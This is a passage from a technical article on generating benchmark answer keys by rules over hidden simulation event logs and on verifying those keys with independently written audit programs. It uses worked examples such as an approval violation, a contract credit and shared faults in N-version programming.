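Once the validator has accepted a proposal, code takes over. Fixed formulas determine, for example, how many hours an engineer has for planned work:

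hours = max(1.5, 6 − 1.5 if on call − 2 if stress is above 80 − 1 if stress is above 60 but not above 80)

An engineer who is on call with a stress level of 70 has 6 − 1.5 − 1 = 3.5 hours available. If an incident occurs, the engine postpones some of that engineer's tasks, starting with the least urgent. Other formulas spread stress from overworked staff to their closest colleagues and determine the route by which a problem reaches a manager. Flynt uses the same division between code and prose in a second benchmark, *OrgForge-IT* (2026), which tests whether models can detect employees who misuse their access.

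### A clock for each person

Early versions of OrgForge drew a random time for each document separately. An alert could then have a later time than the chat thread responding to it, and one engineer could be doing two things at once. If a program independently draws times for k events from the same period, the chance that they fall in the right order is 1/k!, which shrinks quickly as k grows. If the times for the four events of order 17 were all drawn from a single day, that chance would be 1 in 24.

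OrgForge now gives every employee a separate clock. When someone works alone, the engine moves only that person's clock. When people interact, it sets their clocks to the latest time among them, then moves the clocks forward together.

Suppose Ben's clock reads 11:15 when he writes to Carla, who pays the bills, to withdraw his approval. Carla's clock reads 10:40. The engine sets both clocks to 11:15 and adds five minutes for the exchange, so both now read 11:20. Anything Carla does in response must happen after that. Because the log records times as well as dates, the label also no longer depends on which of two events on the same day the program reads first.

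The guarantee covers only the exchanges that the programmer coded as interactions. If the code treated Ben's message as work he did alone, Carla's clock would stay at 10:40, and her reply could come before his message.

Separate clocks can also make the stored state wrong for the event being processed. The engine might process Ben's whole morning before Carla's, and so handle a withdrawal at 11:20 before a payment at 10:50. Ben's approval was still in effect at the time of the payment, but the stored state no longer includes it. A label rule should therefore sort the events by time and rebuild the state from them, instead of using a copy that the engine saved along the way.

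### Silence as a recorded event

Real emails can't establish that something never happened, but a generated event log can, because the generator controls everything that happens in the simulation. In OrgForge, about 15% of customer emails get no response. For each of these, the engine adds a "dropped email" event to the log and creates no later documents about the email. The correct answer to a question about whether anyone acted on the email is therefore no.

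When the company ignores a customer, the engine logs the silence as an explicit event, because a missing reply could instead be the result of a bug. OrgForge also logs periods of deep work that leave no document, and it supports questions about which customers suffered from an outage but never contacted support.

RIKER records absence more simply. Its database lists the clauses missing from each lease, so a question about the pet deposit in a lease with no pet clause has a definite answer, "N/A". For questions about people who don't exist, the program takes unused names from its pools. These names look like the others, but the database shows that they appear in no document.

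### Does model output enter the log?

Only OrgForge's engine adds events to the log, but the content of some events comes from language models. Flynt's claim that models read the log but never write to it is therefore true only in a narrow sense.

The planners' proposals are the most obvious case. A model proposes that two engineers hold a design discussion, and if the validator accepts the proposal, the discussion becomes an event. A model also generates the vendors and customers at the start of the simulation, including the topics they will write about. Neither practice makes a label wrong, because the world is fictional and a discussion that the engine accepts and logs has happened in it, regardless of what proposed it.

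Model-written text can also affect the log in a less visible way, through the engineers' stress levels. At the end of the day, the engine measures the sentiment of the chat messages that models wrote for each engineer, and raises or lowers that engineer's stress by up to 5 points. Flynt considers this compatible with the separation because the effect is small and comes after the day's documents are finished. However, small changes can cross a threshold. An engineer who isn't on call and has a stress level of 58 has six hours for planned work. If a model happens to write that engineer's messages in a gloomy tone, stress could rise to 63, leaving five hours. A ticket might then slip by a day, changing a date in the log.

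The most serious cases are those in which the engine reads a fact from a model's output. Flynt describes this for code review verdicts, discussion thread outcomes and sales deal stages. If the model first returns "changes requested" as a separate field and then writes a review to match, the verdict is a decision like any other. If the model writes the review first and the engine works out the verdict from the prose, the engine is performing extraction. Suppose the review reads "nearly there, but fix the login check before this goes in", and the engine logs an approval. The log then disagrees with the text because of a reading error, and any label that depends on the verdict is circular.

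### Three levels of reproducibility

Even when every verdict is sensible, a model may return a different one next time. A seed controls the engine's random draws but not the model's answers. In the early 22-day run, Flynt didn't fix the seed either, so nobody can recreate that story.

Flynt deals with both problems by dividing OrgForge's output into three tiers. Tier 1 contains the events that the engine fully determines. Tiers 2 and 3 contain the material that can vary between runs, and they supply the documents that a tested system searches. Every benchmark question must be answerable from Tier 1 events alone. This rules out answers that depend on a verdict read from model output, so a model's misreading can't enter the answer key that way.

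The restriction also lets another researcher use a different model to generate new emails and tickets from a published Tier 1 log while keeping the same questions and labels. The new documents still have to state the facts correctly, which Flynt measures separately.

The reference run covers 60 days at a company with 7 vendors, 8 customers and, at the start, 41 employees. It produced 16,792 events and 4,788 documents, or about 280 events a day and 3.5 events per document. For the 22-day run, which produced 1,079 documents, Flynt reports 953 model calls, 349 million output tokens (pieces of words) and a bill of $285. That would be about 367,000 tokens per call, far more than a ticket or chat thread needs, so at least one of these figures is probably wrong, and the cost of a run remains uncertain.

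The 60-day run also shows why the initial state has to accompany the log. Four employees leave during the simulation, and each departure is logged as an event. A fifth had left 639 days before the simulation began, taking knowledge that nobody else had written down. Flynt put this departure in the starting conditions, not in the log. A rule that counted departure events would therefore find four, even if the documents made clear that five people had left.

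Tier 1 is fully deterministic only if nothing earlier in the chain depends on a model. The slipped ticket would not meet this condition, because code computes the delay from an engineer's stress, which depends on the tone of a message. An author could check for such links by running the simulation twice with the same seed but different language models, then comparing the Tier 1 logs. Any difference would show that model output affects the supposedly fixed events. Publishing one finished log avoids the problem for everyone who reuses it, but not for someone who generates a world from a new seed and expects others to be able to reproduce it.

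The restriction also rules out some useful questions, such as those about order 17 that depend on approvals or review verdicts. A generator can keep these questions by drawing the verdict at random with a fixed seed, logging it, and only then prompting a model to write a message that expresses it.

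## Computing answers by rules over the log

A hidden event log lists changes, but most questions are about the situation those changes produced. Order 17, for example, lacked a valid approval on day 4, which no event in its log records directly. A label rule computes this by replaying the events chronologically and stopping at the date in the question.

```
state(log, order, t):
    r ← nobody;  S ← { }
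    for each event e about this order with e.time ≤ t, earliest first:
        request:     r ← e.person
        approval:    add e.person to S
        withdrawal:  remove e.person from S
    return r, S

label(log, order):
    p ← the time of the payment for this order
    if there is no payment: return "not paid"
    r, S ← state(log, order, p)
    if S without r is empty: return "violation"
    return "no violation"
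```

For order 17, `label` returns "violation", as before. The `state` function can also compute other answers, such as whose approvals stood at the end of day 2.

The choice between ≤ and < at the cutoff can change the answer. If the log stores only dates, a replay "as of day 3" with ≤ includes Ben's withdrawal that day, while one with < omits it and leaves his approval in place. *MemDerive* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of memory systems for AI agents, includes events at the cutoff, while *WorldLines* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for household robots, includes only events before it. Either convention works if the question makes clear whether it means the start or the end of the day.

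The simplest questions look up a single value, though not always the latest one. In an example from *WorldLines*, Bob mistakenly sets a coffee timer to 04:00 late one evening. At 06:55 the next morning, the robot corrects it to 07:00. At 07:05, someone asks for both the mistaken time and the corrected one. Replaying the log to a point before the correction gives the mistaken time, and replaying it to the cutoff gives the corrected one. A program sets the cutoff, the answer and the supporting events for each question, and a language model only rewords the question.

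### Counts that depend on other answers

Counting is harder when no event states which items belong in the count. One question in *MemDerive* is how many of Vera's business trips in 2026 go outside her home country. These are the relevant events, all in invented places:

| Month | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Records place Vera's office in Ashfell. Ashfell and Corby are in Corvia, Lunmar is in Meleth, and Halewick is in Drossel |
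| February | Someone books a hotel in Lunmar for trip Anser |
| March | Someone books a hotel in Halewick for trip Grus |
| April | Someone books a hotel in Halewick for trip Ibex |
| June | Vera's travel record lists Anser, Grus and Ibex, and no other trips |
| July | The hotel for Grus changes from Halewick to Corby |

Gao and colleagues write their label rules in Datalog, a language in which a rule derives the fact on its left whenever the facts on its right hold. Three rules are enough here:

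```
country(T, N) ← dest(T, C), cityIn(C, N)
home(P, N)    ← basedIn(P, C), cityIn(C, N)
outside(P, T) ← trip(P, T), country(T, N), home(P, M), N ≠ M
```

A trip's country is the country of its destination city, and a person's home country is the country of the city they work from. A trip is outside the home country if the two differ. The program keeps the latest version of each fact, applies the rules until they produce no new facts, and counts the results. The answer is three at the end of June but two in August, because Grus now goes to a city in Vera's home country. The July message is about a hotel, and a reader has to infer that it changes the count.

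Events in *MemDerive* can also change the rules, as when a company revises its spending policy. The pseudocode for order 17 avoids this complication by having only one policy. Suppose the company drops its approval requirement on day 5, and someone asks on day 6 whether the payment on day 4 was a violation. A program that applies the newest policy to every event would return "no". To judge the payment by the policy in force on day 4, the program also has to replay the policy changes up to that day.

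If a language model did the counting instead, its mistakes would enter the answer key. In *When Agent Memory Needs to Compute* (2026), models read complete histories of an agent's actions and answered the same counting question about each. They were right for 100% of the histories with 14 events and 80% of those with 53. A correct counting program remains accurate even on the thousands of events in an OrgForge log.

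### The $200 credit

One question in OrgForge is why the invoice for a customer called Acme Corp includes a $200 credit. Acme's contract entitles it to a credit when the company billing it takes too long to fix an outage. Flynt traces the answer through six events with the same incident number.

1. On day 8 at 09:15, an incident opens after a failure in Redis, a database system that Acme depends on.
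2. At 09:18, the engine raises Acme's support ticket to urgent.
3. At 09:20, it marks Acme's contract renewal as at risk.
4. At 11:42, Acme emails a complaint.
5. On day 10 at 23:32, the incident ends, after 62.3 hours.
6. After the simulation, a program generates the invoice.

Acme pays $60,000 a year, or $5,000 a month. The credit is 2% of the monthly amount for each breach day, which comes to $100 a day. Flynt defines breach days as the calendar days that the incident spans, minus one day allowed for fixing it. The incident spans days 8, 9 and 10, so

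breach days = max(0, 3 − 1) = 2

credit = $5,000 × 0.02 × 2 = $200

The arithmetic is exact, but it depends on counting calendar days. A one-day allowance could also mean 24 hours. Subtracting 24 hours from 62.3 leaves 38.3 hours, or about 1.6 days, and the credit then depends on how the fraction is handled.

| Way of counting | Breach days | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar days, minus one | 2 | $200 |
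| Elapsed time minus 24 hours, pro rata | 1.6 | About $160 |
| Elapsed time minus 24 hours, whole days only | 1 | $100 |
| Elapsed time minus 24 hours, rounded up | 2 | $200 |

The first and last methods agree here only by chance. A two-minute outage from 23:59 to 00:01 counts as two days under the calendar rule and earns Acme $100, but it earns nothing under the method that rounds up. An outage from 00:01 to 23:59 on a single day earns nothing under either method.

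Flynt's rule is valid because a contract can count calendar days, but the label is correct only under that definition. A second program written to the same definition would repeat the choice, and a tested system asked to calculate the credit would need the definition too. Flynt's question avoids this problem because the amount is in the question and the invoice lists the two breach days. The system has to find the cause by combining information from several documents.

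The example also shows why a rule should take its dates from the log. The incident's postmortem, the report that explains what went wrong, is dated day 9, a day before the incident ended. Someone who took that date as the end of the incident would count two calendar days and calculate a credit of $100.

### Questions about what comes next

Some benchmarks give a system the start of a process and ask it to predict the rest. The label rule computes the answer from the part of the log that the system can't see. *A Framework for Object-Centric Predictive Monitoring of Collaborative Processes* defines fourteen prediction targets, including the next participant to act, the time until the next message and whether a given participant will act again.

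The paper's running example is a medical case involving a patient, a gynecologist and a laboratory. Suppose the system has seen everything up to the blood draw at 07:17:18. The hidden remainder is as follows:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 07:17:21 | The gynecologist sends the blood sample |
| 07:17:25 | The laboratory receives the sample and analyses it |
| 07:17:27 | The laboratory sends the results |
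| 07:17:30 | The gynecologist receives the results |
| 07:17:33 | The gynecologist sends a prescription |
| 07:17:38 | The patient receives the prescription |

The next participant is therefore the gynecologist. The next sending event is 3 seconds away and the next receiving event is 7 seconds away. The laboratory will act again, but the label would be "false" if the cutoff were just after the laboratory sent the results.

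The label for the number of messages remaining is six, although most people would count three: the sample, the results and the prescription. The source logs don't link the sending of a message to its receipt, so the framework treats the two events as separate message objects. As with the breach days, the count is exact under the framework's definition, but a reader might not guess that definition.

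The label functions form a standalone library. Each function takes a log, a case and a cutoff, plus a parameter such as a participant. The library contains no code for training models or preparing their inputs, so the same labels can be used with any predictor, and changing a predictor can't alter the labels.

The functions also need a value to return when nothing is left to predict. Most return a special value meaning "no further event", but the function for remaining time returns 0 once a participant has finished. On the largest log in the paper, four of the message-related targets had no further event at 70% to 77% of the cutoffs. The paper excluded these cutoffs from training and evaluation because learning to predict "no further event" is a different task. The scores on these targets therefore don't measure whether a model can tell that the messages have ended.

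That log also shows that labels computed purely from a log can match it exactly and still misstate what happened. It comes from real incident records at Volvo IT, which don't record messages between organisational units. The paper therefore infers a hand-over whenever the responsible unit changes, and adds a sending event for each one. It marks these events as artificial but includes them in the message counts.

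### What did not happen

To find the customers who were affected by an outage but never contacted support, a program computes the set A of affected customers and the set C of customers who made contact, and returns those in A but not in C. In OrgForge, a customer belongs to A if the failed component is on the list of components it depends on. Acme's list contains Redis and Kafka, so a Redis failure affects it. A customer that depends only on Kafka and PostgreSQL is unaffected, so the program leaves it out even if it never contacted support.

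This calculation requires a complete log. If one support ticket is missing, the program wrongly includes a customer who did contact support and gives no sign of the error. The calculation relies on the closed-world assumption, which treats anything absent from a database as false. This assumption is safe for a generated log only if the generator logs every event of the relevant kind.

*GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) applies this approach to many kinds of missing response. An author specifies a trigger event, the response that should follow, the identifier they must share and the longest allowed gap between them. For example, a serious customer complaint might require a postmortem with the same ticket number. The program then searches the log for triggers with no matching response. Flynt applies 19 of these trigger-response pairs to an OrgForge log of 22,530 events.

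The allowed gap affects the answers. If it is ten days and someone writes the postmortem on the eleventh, the rule finds no response even though the document exists. The label "no" would then be wrong for "Was a postmortem written?" but right for "Was a postmortem written within ten days?" The end of the simulation causes a similar problem. A complaint on day 58 of a 60-day run leaves only two days for a response, so a careful rule would skip it.

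*MemDerive* is stricter. It gives a count, a total or an empty set a definite label only if an event marks the list as complete. Until Vera's travel record arrives in June, the label for her trips is "unknown", because there might be others besides the three foreign bookings already visible. Of the 1,503 labels, 190 are "unknown" and 137 are what Gao and colleagues call justified zeros, where the history establishes that the answer is zero or empty.

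The stricter standard makes sense because the rule in *MemDerive* determines what someone could conclude from the history so far, while OrgForge's rule determines what happened in the simulated company.

### The world, the text and what one person could know

A label can describe what happened in the world, what the text entails, or what a particular person could have known. The rule needs a different input for each, and the three answers can differ.

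Suppose Carla pays for order 17 on day 4. In one version of the story, Ben withdraws his approval in an email that only Ana receives. In the other, he phones Ana, and no document mentions the call.

| Question | Input to the rule | Ben emails Ana | Ben phones Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the payment a violation? | The whole log | Yes | Yes |
| Does the text show that it was? | Facts stated in the documents | Yes | No |
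| Could Carla have known on day 4? | Facts available to Carla by then | No | No |

In the phone version, a careful reader should answer "no violation" if the benchmark's instructions say that the documents include every approval and withdrawal, and "unknown" if the instructions don't say this. An answer key computed from the whole log marks both answers wrong.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Temporal Reasoning Benchmarking Framework for LRMs*, compute labels for what the text entails. LRMs are large reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Their generator, TRACE, produces statements about the relative timing of events, such as "A overlaps B". It uses Allen's interval algebra, which lists the 13 ways two periods of time can be related. A solver starts with all 13 for each pair of events and eliminates those that the stated facts rule out.

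If A is before B and B is before C, then A must be before C. But if A overlaps B and B overlaps C, A might end before C starts, end exactly when C starts, or overlap C. The correct answer to "Is A before C?" would then be "unsure".

TRACE's scorer recognises "Unsure" as a response, but it is never the correct one because Zhou and colleagues keep a pair of events only if exactly one relation survives, so every label is "yes" or "no". This keeps the answer key simple, but a model gets no credit for identifying questions that the facts leave open. The rule also excludes some questions with definite answers. In the example with three surviving relations, the answer to "Is A after C?" is "no" under all three, but TRACE would drop the pair. *MemDerive* keeps its open questions and labels them "unknown".

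TRACE has no hidden timeline, but its key isn't circular, because the generator chooses the facts before fixed templates put them into words.

For questions about a person's knowledge, the rule must determine what that person could access and when. One example question in *GroundEval* is whether Morgan could have known on 5 March that Acme might leave. A report containing this warning appeared on 12 March, so Morgan couldn't have read it a week earlier. Flynt gives each role access to certain systems, such as email or the sales database. The rule checks whether the document existed by the given date in a system that the person's role could access.

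In another case, the answer depends on how access is defined. The question is whether Patty, who works in human resources, could have known by 24 February about a design discussion between Jax and Morgan. The label is "no" because the discussion is recorded in meeting transcripts that Patty's role doesn't allow her to open. The tested agent found that Patty had attended at least one meeting with both of them, on 12 January, and answered "yes". Flynt treats this as confusing attendance with permission, which is correct under the benchmark's rule. But people who attend a meeting hear what others say there, whether or not they can open the transcript later. If the January meeting was the design discussion, Patty did know about it, and the label is correct only about her access to records.

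Lists of who witnessed each event would allow a broader rule. The robot's memory system in *WorldLines* uses such lists, storing an event only if the robot was among the observers. If Bob says the laptop is on the sofa, the memory stores this as a report, which is weaker evidence than seeing the laptop there. Once the robot has seen the laptop, fixed rules downgrade that knowledge from "fresh" to "stale" or "uncertain" as other people do things that might have moved it. Zhang and colleagues use these rules to help the robot answer questions, but a label rule could use the same lists to determine what Patty had heard.

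### When a model writes the reference answer

Some answers are hard to compute. *SLS-BENCH* (Iakovlev, Spanring and Flechl, 2026) tests whether AI agents can explain a computer failure from about 56,000 lines of system messages. The agent has to describe the system, go through the failure phase by phase, and diagnose the cause, giving evidence and a level of confidence. Reference answers average 2,400 words.

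For each of 90 real incident reports, the benchmark has a hidden record, which the paper calls an incident model. A language model writes this record, listing the system's components, the messages that each can produce, and how often those messages appear as the failure develops. The language model also writes a simulator that generates the messages from the record. A language model then reads the incident model and writes the reference answer, so no rule computes the label.

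This avoids the circularity of f(X), since the reference doesn't come from reading the messages the agent receives. A model's errors can still enter the key. The writer might misread the incident model. It might also include a cause that never shows up in the messages, such as a silent hardware fault, even though it is prompted to describe only what someone could observe in them. The simulator might also contain a bug that makes the messages depart from the incident model while the reference follows it.

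Iakovlev and colleagues check each reference with another run of the same model, GPT-5.2, and accept it only after several consecutive passes. To test the checkers, they planted errors in 50 accepted examples of each kind of material, and the checkers caught 98%. This is good evidence against careless mistakes, but a misunderstanding shared by the writer and checker would still pass every round. They acknowledge that their scores depend on the references matching the evidence in the messages.

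A label rule could supply parts of the reference, but it couldn't easily replace all of it, because a diagnosis involves judging which evidence matters and how confident to be. The incident model already divides the failure into phases, and the simulator gives every message an exact time, so a program could compute when the failure began, which component reported the first error and how far the error rate rose. A model would then only have to write the explanation around those facts.

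## Checking the answer key with a second implementation

A label rule gives exact answers from a hidden event log, but the program that applies the rule may contain bugs. An audit implementation is a second, separately written program that recomputes the labels so that developers can compare the two sets. Where the sets differ, either program may have a bug, or the rule may allow two readings.

The comparison finds only mistakes that the two programs don't share, so the audit should have as little as possible in common with the original. Ideally, a different person writes it, because someone who wrongly thinks that a withdrawal takes effect the next day will make that mistake in both programs. The programs should share no code, since a bug in a shared sorting function would affect both. The audit should read the raw log, not a table that the original program has cleaned. Whoever writes the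 audit should work from the written rule without seeing the original code, or they will copy what that code does.

A different method helps too. The label program for order 17 replays the events and keeps a running set of approvals. An audit can test each approval separately instead:

```
audit(log, order):
    p ← the date of the payment for this order
    if there is no payment: return "not paid"
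    for each approval a of this order with a.date ≤ p:
        if a.person is not the requester, and
           a.person did not withdraw on any date d with a.date ≤ d < p:
            return "no violation"
    return "violation"
```

A system being tested should not help set the answer key. *A Benchmark Suite and Ground-Truth Methodology for Formal Verification of IEC 61131-3* (2026) tests tools that verify factory-control programs, and one of those tools also helped set some labels by consensus. Every "safe" label therefore needs another basis, either the way the program was built or a checker with a different architecture. Only 18 of the 83 program variants depend on consensus.

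### Tracing a disagreement

Both programs label every order. When their labels differ, someone reads the rule and the events for that order and finds the cause. In all three histories below, Ana requests the order on day 1.

| History | Label program | Audit | Cause of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben approves on day 2 and withdraws on day 3; the company pays on day 4 | Violation | Violation | None |
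| Ben approves on day 2, withdraws on day 3 and approves again on day 4; the company pays on day 5 | No violation | Violation, in a draft that ignores anyone who has ever withdrawn | Bug in the audit |
| Ben approves on day 2 and withdraws on day 4; the company pays on day 4 | Violation | No violation | Ambiguous rule |

In the second history, Ben's new approval is clearly in effect on day 5, so the draft audit is wrong and its author corrects it.

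The third history has no clear answer if the log stores only dates. The rule requires an approval "in effect when the company pays", and the log doesn't show whether Ben withdrew his approval before or after the payment. The label program applies every event dated on or before the day of payment, while the audit treats an approval as lasting until the end of the day Ben withdraws it. Both readings are reasonable. The authors can log times as well as dates, add a sentence to the rule, or drop such orders from the benchmark. If they only edit the audit to match the label program, the two programs will agree, but the question will still have two defensible answers and the scorer will mark one of them wrong.

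*EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents in software where a record changes during the task, as when a clinic moves an appointment. Before scoring an attempt, it applies rules to decide whether the attempt counts, and records the decision. The rules require, for example, that the change happened exactly once and only after the agent had seen the old value. A separate program, written from the text of the rules, used the raw logs to decide again whether each attempt counted. It matched the original decision on all 82 attempts, counting 78 and excluding 4.

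But that result describes the rules as the software applied them. The audit counted only 71 attempts under the rules as registered in advance. The other seven broke a rule about the screenshot of the review step. In five of them the agent had received the review information only as text, and in two it never reached that step. The rules were also open to interpretation, and the audit's log lists 14 points where its authors had to choose a reading. They made two of these choices after looking at the data, and the perfect agreement depends partly on those choices. One was whether an agent may look again at an earlier screenshot, and the stricter reading would have excluded 14 more attempts.

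### Audits with agreement counts

Published audits of labels computed from a hidden event log are rare. The clearest is by Yang and colleagues, whose benchmark covers the daily lives of invented people. They report that an independent implementation, written for an internal audit, reproduced all 34,560 labels exactly. For nine of the 18 question templates, the label depends on both the log and structured annotations from the sources, such as planned commitments. The generator sets these annotations before it writes any text, so the answer key still doesn't depend on extracting information from that text.

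The rules for computing answers select a range of days, count events, take ratios and apply thresholds, so two programmers could easily handle boundary cases differently. In the question about home-cooked meals, the options were under 40%, 40 to 69%, and 70% or more. If the accountant had cooked 64 of the 92 meals, the share would have been 69.6%, which fits none of the options as worded. A program that rounds to whole percentages would choose the top option, while one that checks whether the share is below 70 would choose the middle one. An audit over thousands of invented people will probably include such a case.

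*SynthCorp* (2026), a platform that generates company data and questions about it, uses a partial check. Language models help derive the program that computes each answer, and the generator then audits that program against the log. One of the audit's four criteria is that the program never reads an outdated table. The generator discards tasks that fail and grades the rest as "log-verified", "corroborated" or "unverified", so users can tell which answers the log confirms.

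The method also works on real records when the questions are about the records themselves. *BTS-AgentBench* (Kim and Lee, 2026) turns sensor readings from buildings into tasks for AI agents. Independent checks compared all 89 test episodes with the raw files. An independent audit of all 41 test episodes from a second collection of sensor data found no mismatches. The log contains only what the sensors recorded, so if a thermometer were faulty, both programs would be wrong about the actual temperature.

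### All 5,120 cases

If a rule has few enough possible inputs, the two programs can be run on all of them. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026) uses a set of rules this small to label chatbot responses for safety training. A language model assigns each prompt and response one of ten topics and a value for each of nine yes/no attributes, such as whether the user wants step-by-step instructions. Eight rules then turn these values into a verdict such as "justified refusal" or "harmful compliance".

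There are 10 × 2⁹ = 5,120 possible combinations. The original program evaluates the rules with a solver, which is software for checking logical formulas, while the audit writes the rules out as plain Boolean conditions. The two gave the same result for all 5,120 combinations.

The two programs agreed that no rule applies to 476 of those combinations. Working through the published rules shows that 384 of these have a topic that the model marked "out of scope". In the other 92, someone asks about a sensitive topic without an educational, historical or fictional framing and without requesting a method or steps. A plain question about a sensitive subject that gets a plain answer therefore receives no verdict. Counting the outcomes exposed this gap. Checking only whether the programs agreed would have missed it, because both have the same gap.

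The audit also covers only the rules. A language model assigns the attributes that the rules use, and the audit can't detect errors in those attributes. Lyu and Rahmani compared the model's attributes with the most common answer of six human raters. Of the 182 prompts they could compare on whether the prompt requested step-by-step instructions, the model wrongly marked 43 as requesting them. When they replaced the prompt attributes with another model's, 46 of 465 preference labels reversed and 10 disappeared, even though the rules gave exactly reproducible labels each time.

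### Answers that the benchmark's own rule can't reach

An outsider can check a published answer key without the original code if the rule for deriving the answers is public. One section of MemoryAgentBench, a benchmark of AI agents' memory, contains long numbered lists of facts in which later statements contradict earlier ones. Under the instructions, the system must use the newest statement. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold*, wrote a program that applies this rule literally, without a language model. It parses each statement with fixed patterns, keeps the latest value for each fact and follows links between facts to reach an answer.

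The program answered 642 of the 800 questions correctly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sorted the other 158 by cause:

| Cause | Questions |
|---|---|
| The latest facts lead to the released answer, but the program missed it | 78 |
| Only overwritten facts lead to the released answer | 67 |
| The program could not parse a statement it needed | 13 |

In one of the 67, statement 158 gives the capital of India as New Delhi and statement 341 changes it to Grosseto. The question asks for the capital of the country where a certain footballer's sport began, and the released answer is New Delhi. A system that follows the instructions answers Grosseto and is marked wrong. A system that followed them perfectly would score about 92% on the whole section.

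Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84.7% on the questions that the program solved and 10.4% on the 67. Most of the 67 are harder anyway because they require several steps, but the gap remains among multi-step questions alone (74.4% against 8.3%). On the longest list, the model got almost all the multi-step questions wrong in both groups, so the comparison there is not very informative. Pakhomov and Nijkamp claim only that the latest facts, as their program parses them, don't lead to the 67 answers, not that those answers are wrong. Even so, a key that contradicts the benchmark's instructions is hard to defend.

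More than half of the disagreements probably came from the audit's limitations. MemoryAgentBench has no structured log, so the program had to extract the facts from text. An audit that reads a hidden event log doesn't need to parse text, so a larger share of its disagreements should come from faults in the rule or the key.

### What zero disagreements establish

The two programs for Lyu and Rahmani's rules agree on every possible input, so they are equivalent. Yang and colleagues checked every label in their released benchmark, so no disagreements remain in it, although a new seed could still produce one.

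For cases outside the comparison, the authors can only estimate. Suppose that the programs disagree on a share d of all cases. The chance that n randomly chosen cases all match is (1 − d)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest d that is still reasonably compatible with zero disagreements:

d = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

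| Comparison | Cases, all matching | Upper bound on disagreement (3/n) |
|---|---|---|
| BTS-AgentBench, second collection | 41 | 7.3% |
| EnvOS attempts | 82 | 3.7% |
| One of Yang and colleagues' 18 question templates | 1,920 | 0.16% |

The bound assumes independent random draws, and few audits meet that condition. The 82 EnvOS attempts come from five blocks of related experiments. Kim and Lee's 41 cases are all test episodes, so the 7.3% may not apply to the rest of that collection's 204 episodes.

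Random sampling is also a poor way to find rare problems. If one order in 1,000 has a withdrawal and a payment on the same day, a sample of 82 orders has only an 8% chance of including one. Generating the awkward cases deliberately works better. If three people can each request, approve or withdraw, and the order can be paid, there are ten possible events. If each event can fall on the same day as the one before it or on the next day, there are about 34 million histories of up to six events. An ordinary computer can run both programs on all of them.

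A test can also be too easy to reveal errors. *DatalogBench* (2026), which tests whether language models can write Datalog programs, notes that every reference program for its 136 tasks produces the expected output. But a program could do that while containing a rule that never affects any output. Similarly, if no order in the log had a withdrawal, a label program that ignored withdrawals would still match a correct audit.

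Even perfect agreement doesn't show that the labels are right. The agreement formula for yes/no questions applies here too, with the audit in place of the tested system. The two programs disagree on a fraction a + b − 2c of the labels, where a and b are their error rates and c is the fraction that both get wrong. Since c can't be larger than a or b, the programs agree on every label only when a = b = c, which means that any errors are shared by both.

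Both programs are certain to share some errors because they start from the same log and the same rule. If the generator failed to log Ben's withdrawal, both would return "no violation". If a contract's one-day allowance really meant 24 hours, two programs that counted calendar days would both calculate the wrong credit. If all errors were independent instead, a perfect match would be strong evidence that both programs were correct, because two programs that were each wrong on 1% of 34,560 labels would disagree on about 684 of them.

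### Separate programmers, same mistakes

Programmers who never communicate can still make the same mistakes. In the 1980s, some engineers proposed testing safety-critical software by writing it twice and treating the output as correct whenever the two versions agreed. An audit implementation relies on the same reasoning. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested the underlying assumption that separately written versions fail independently.

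Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities independently write the same program, which reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Every program first had to pass 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 tests, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), but they did so on 1,255. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

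Four of the programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with rounded numbers. When testing whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one programmer checked for only one of the two possible angles, 0° and 180°. Knight and Leveson blamed neither mistake on the specification, which they had already corrected after an earlier experiment. Supporters of multi-version programming disputed the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misrepresenting it. According to Shape of Code, other researchers replicated the result, with varying rates of shared faults.

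An audit can catch a mistake even when both programs make it. It misses the mistake completely only if both programs give the same wrong answer in every case the mistake affects. In the experiment, the straight-line mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did. If these had been a label program and its audit, they could have agreed on 37 wrong answers, but they would have disagreed on the other 194. Tracing any one of those disagreements would have led to the mistake.

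### One language model as both programmers

A language model can now write both the label program and the audit in minutes, but it may make the same mistake in both. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents and the original specification. Forty-eight programs, written with five agent systems in three programming languages, passed the 200 tests. On a million further tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently.

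The most common mistake was again geometric. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. Several agents made this mistake, and it appeared in all three languages. Of the 146 pairs of faulty programs written in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same tests. Writing the audit in Rust and the label program in Python therefore doesn't by itself make them independent.

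Some of the other failures occurred because the specification was ambiguous about how to measure an angle. An audit should expose this kind of problem, as with order 17's same-day withdrawal. But if one model writes both programs, it may interpret the ambiguous sentence the same way each time, and nobody will notice that another reading exists.

Using a different model helps somewhat. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming problems. They measured how much reliability improved when several programs voted on each answer, as a share of the improvement expected if the programs failed independently. Groups of three or five programs achieved 43 to 44% of that expected improvement, while groups from a single model achieved less than 30%. The choice of models mattered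 much more than the programming language or the prompt.

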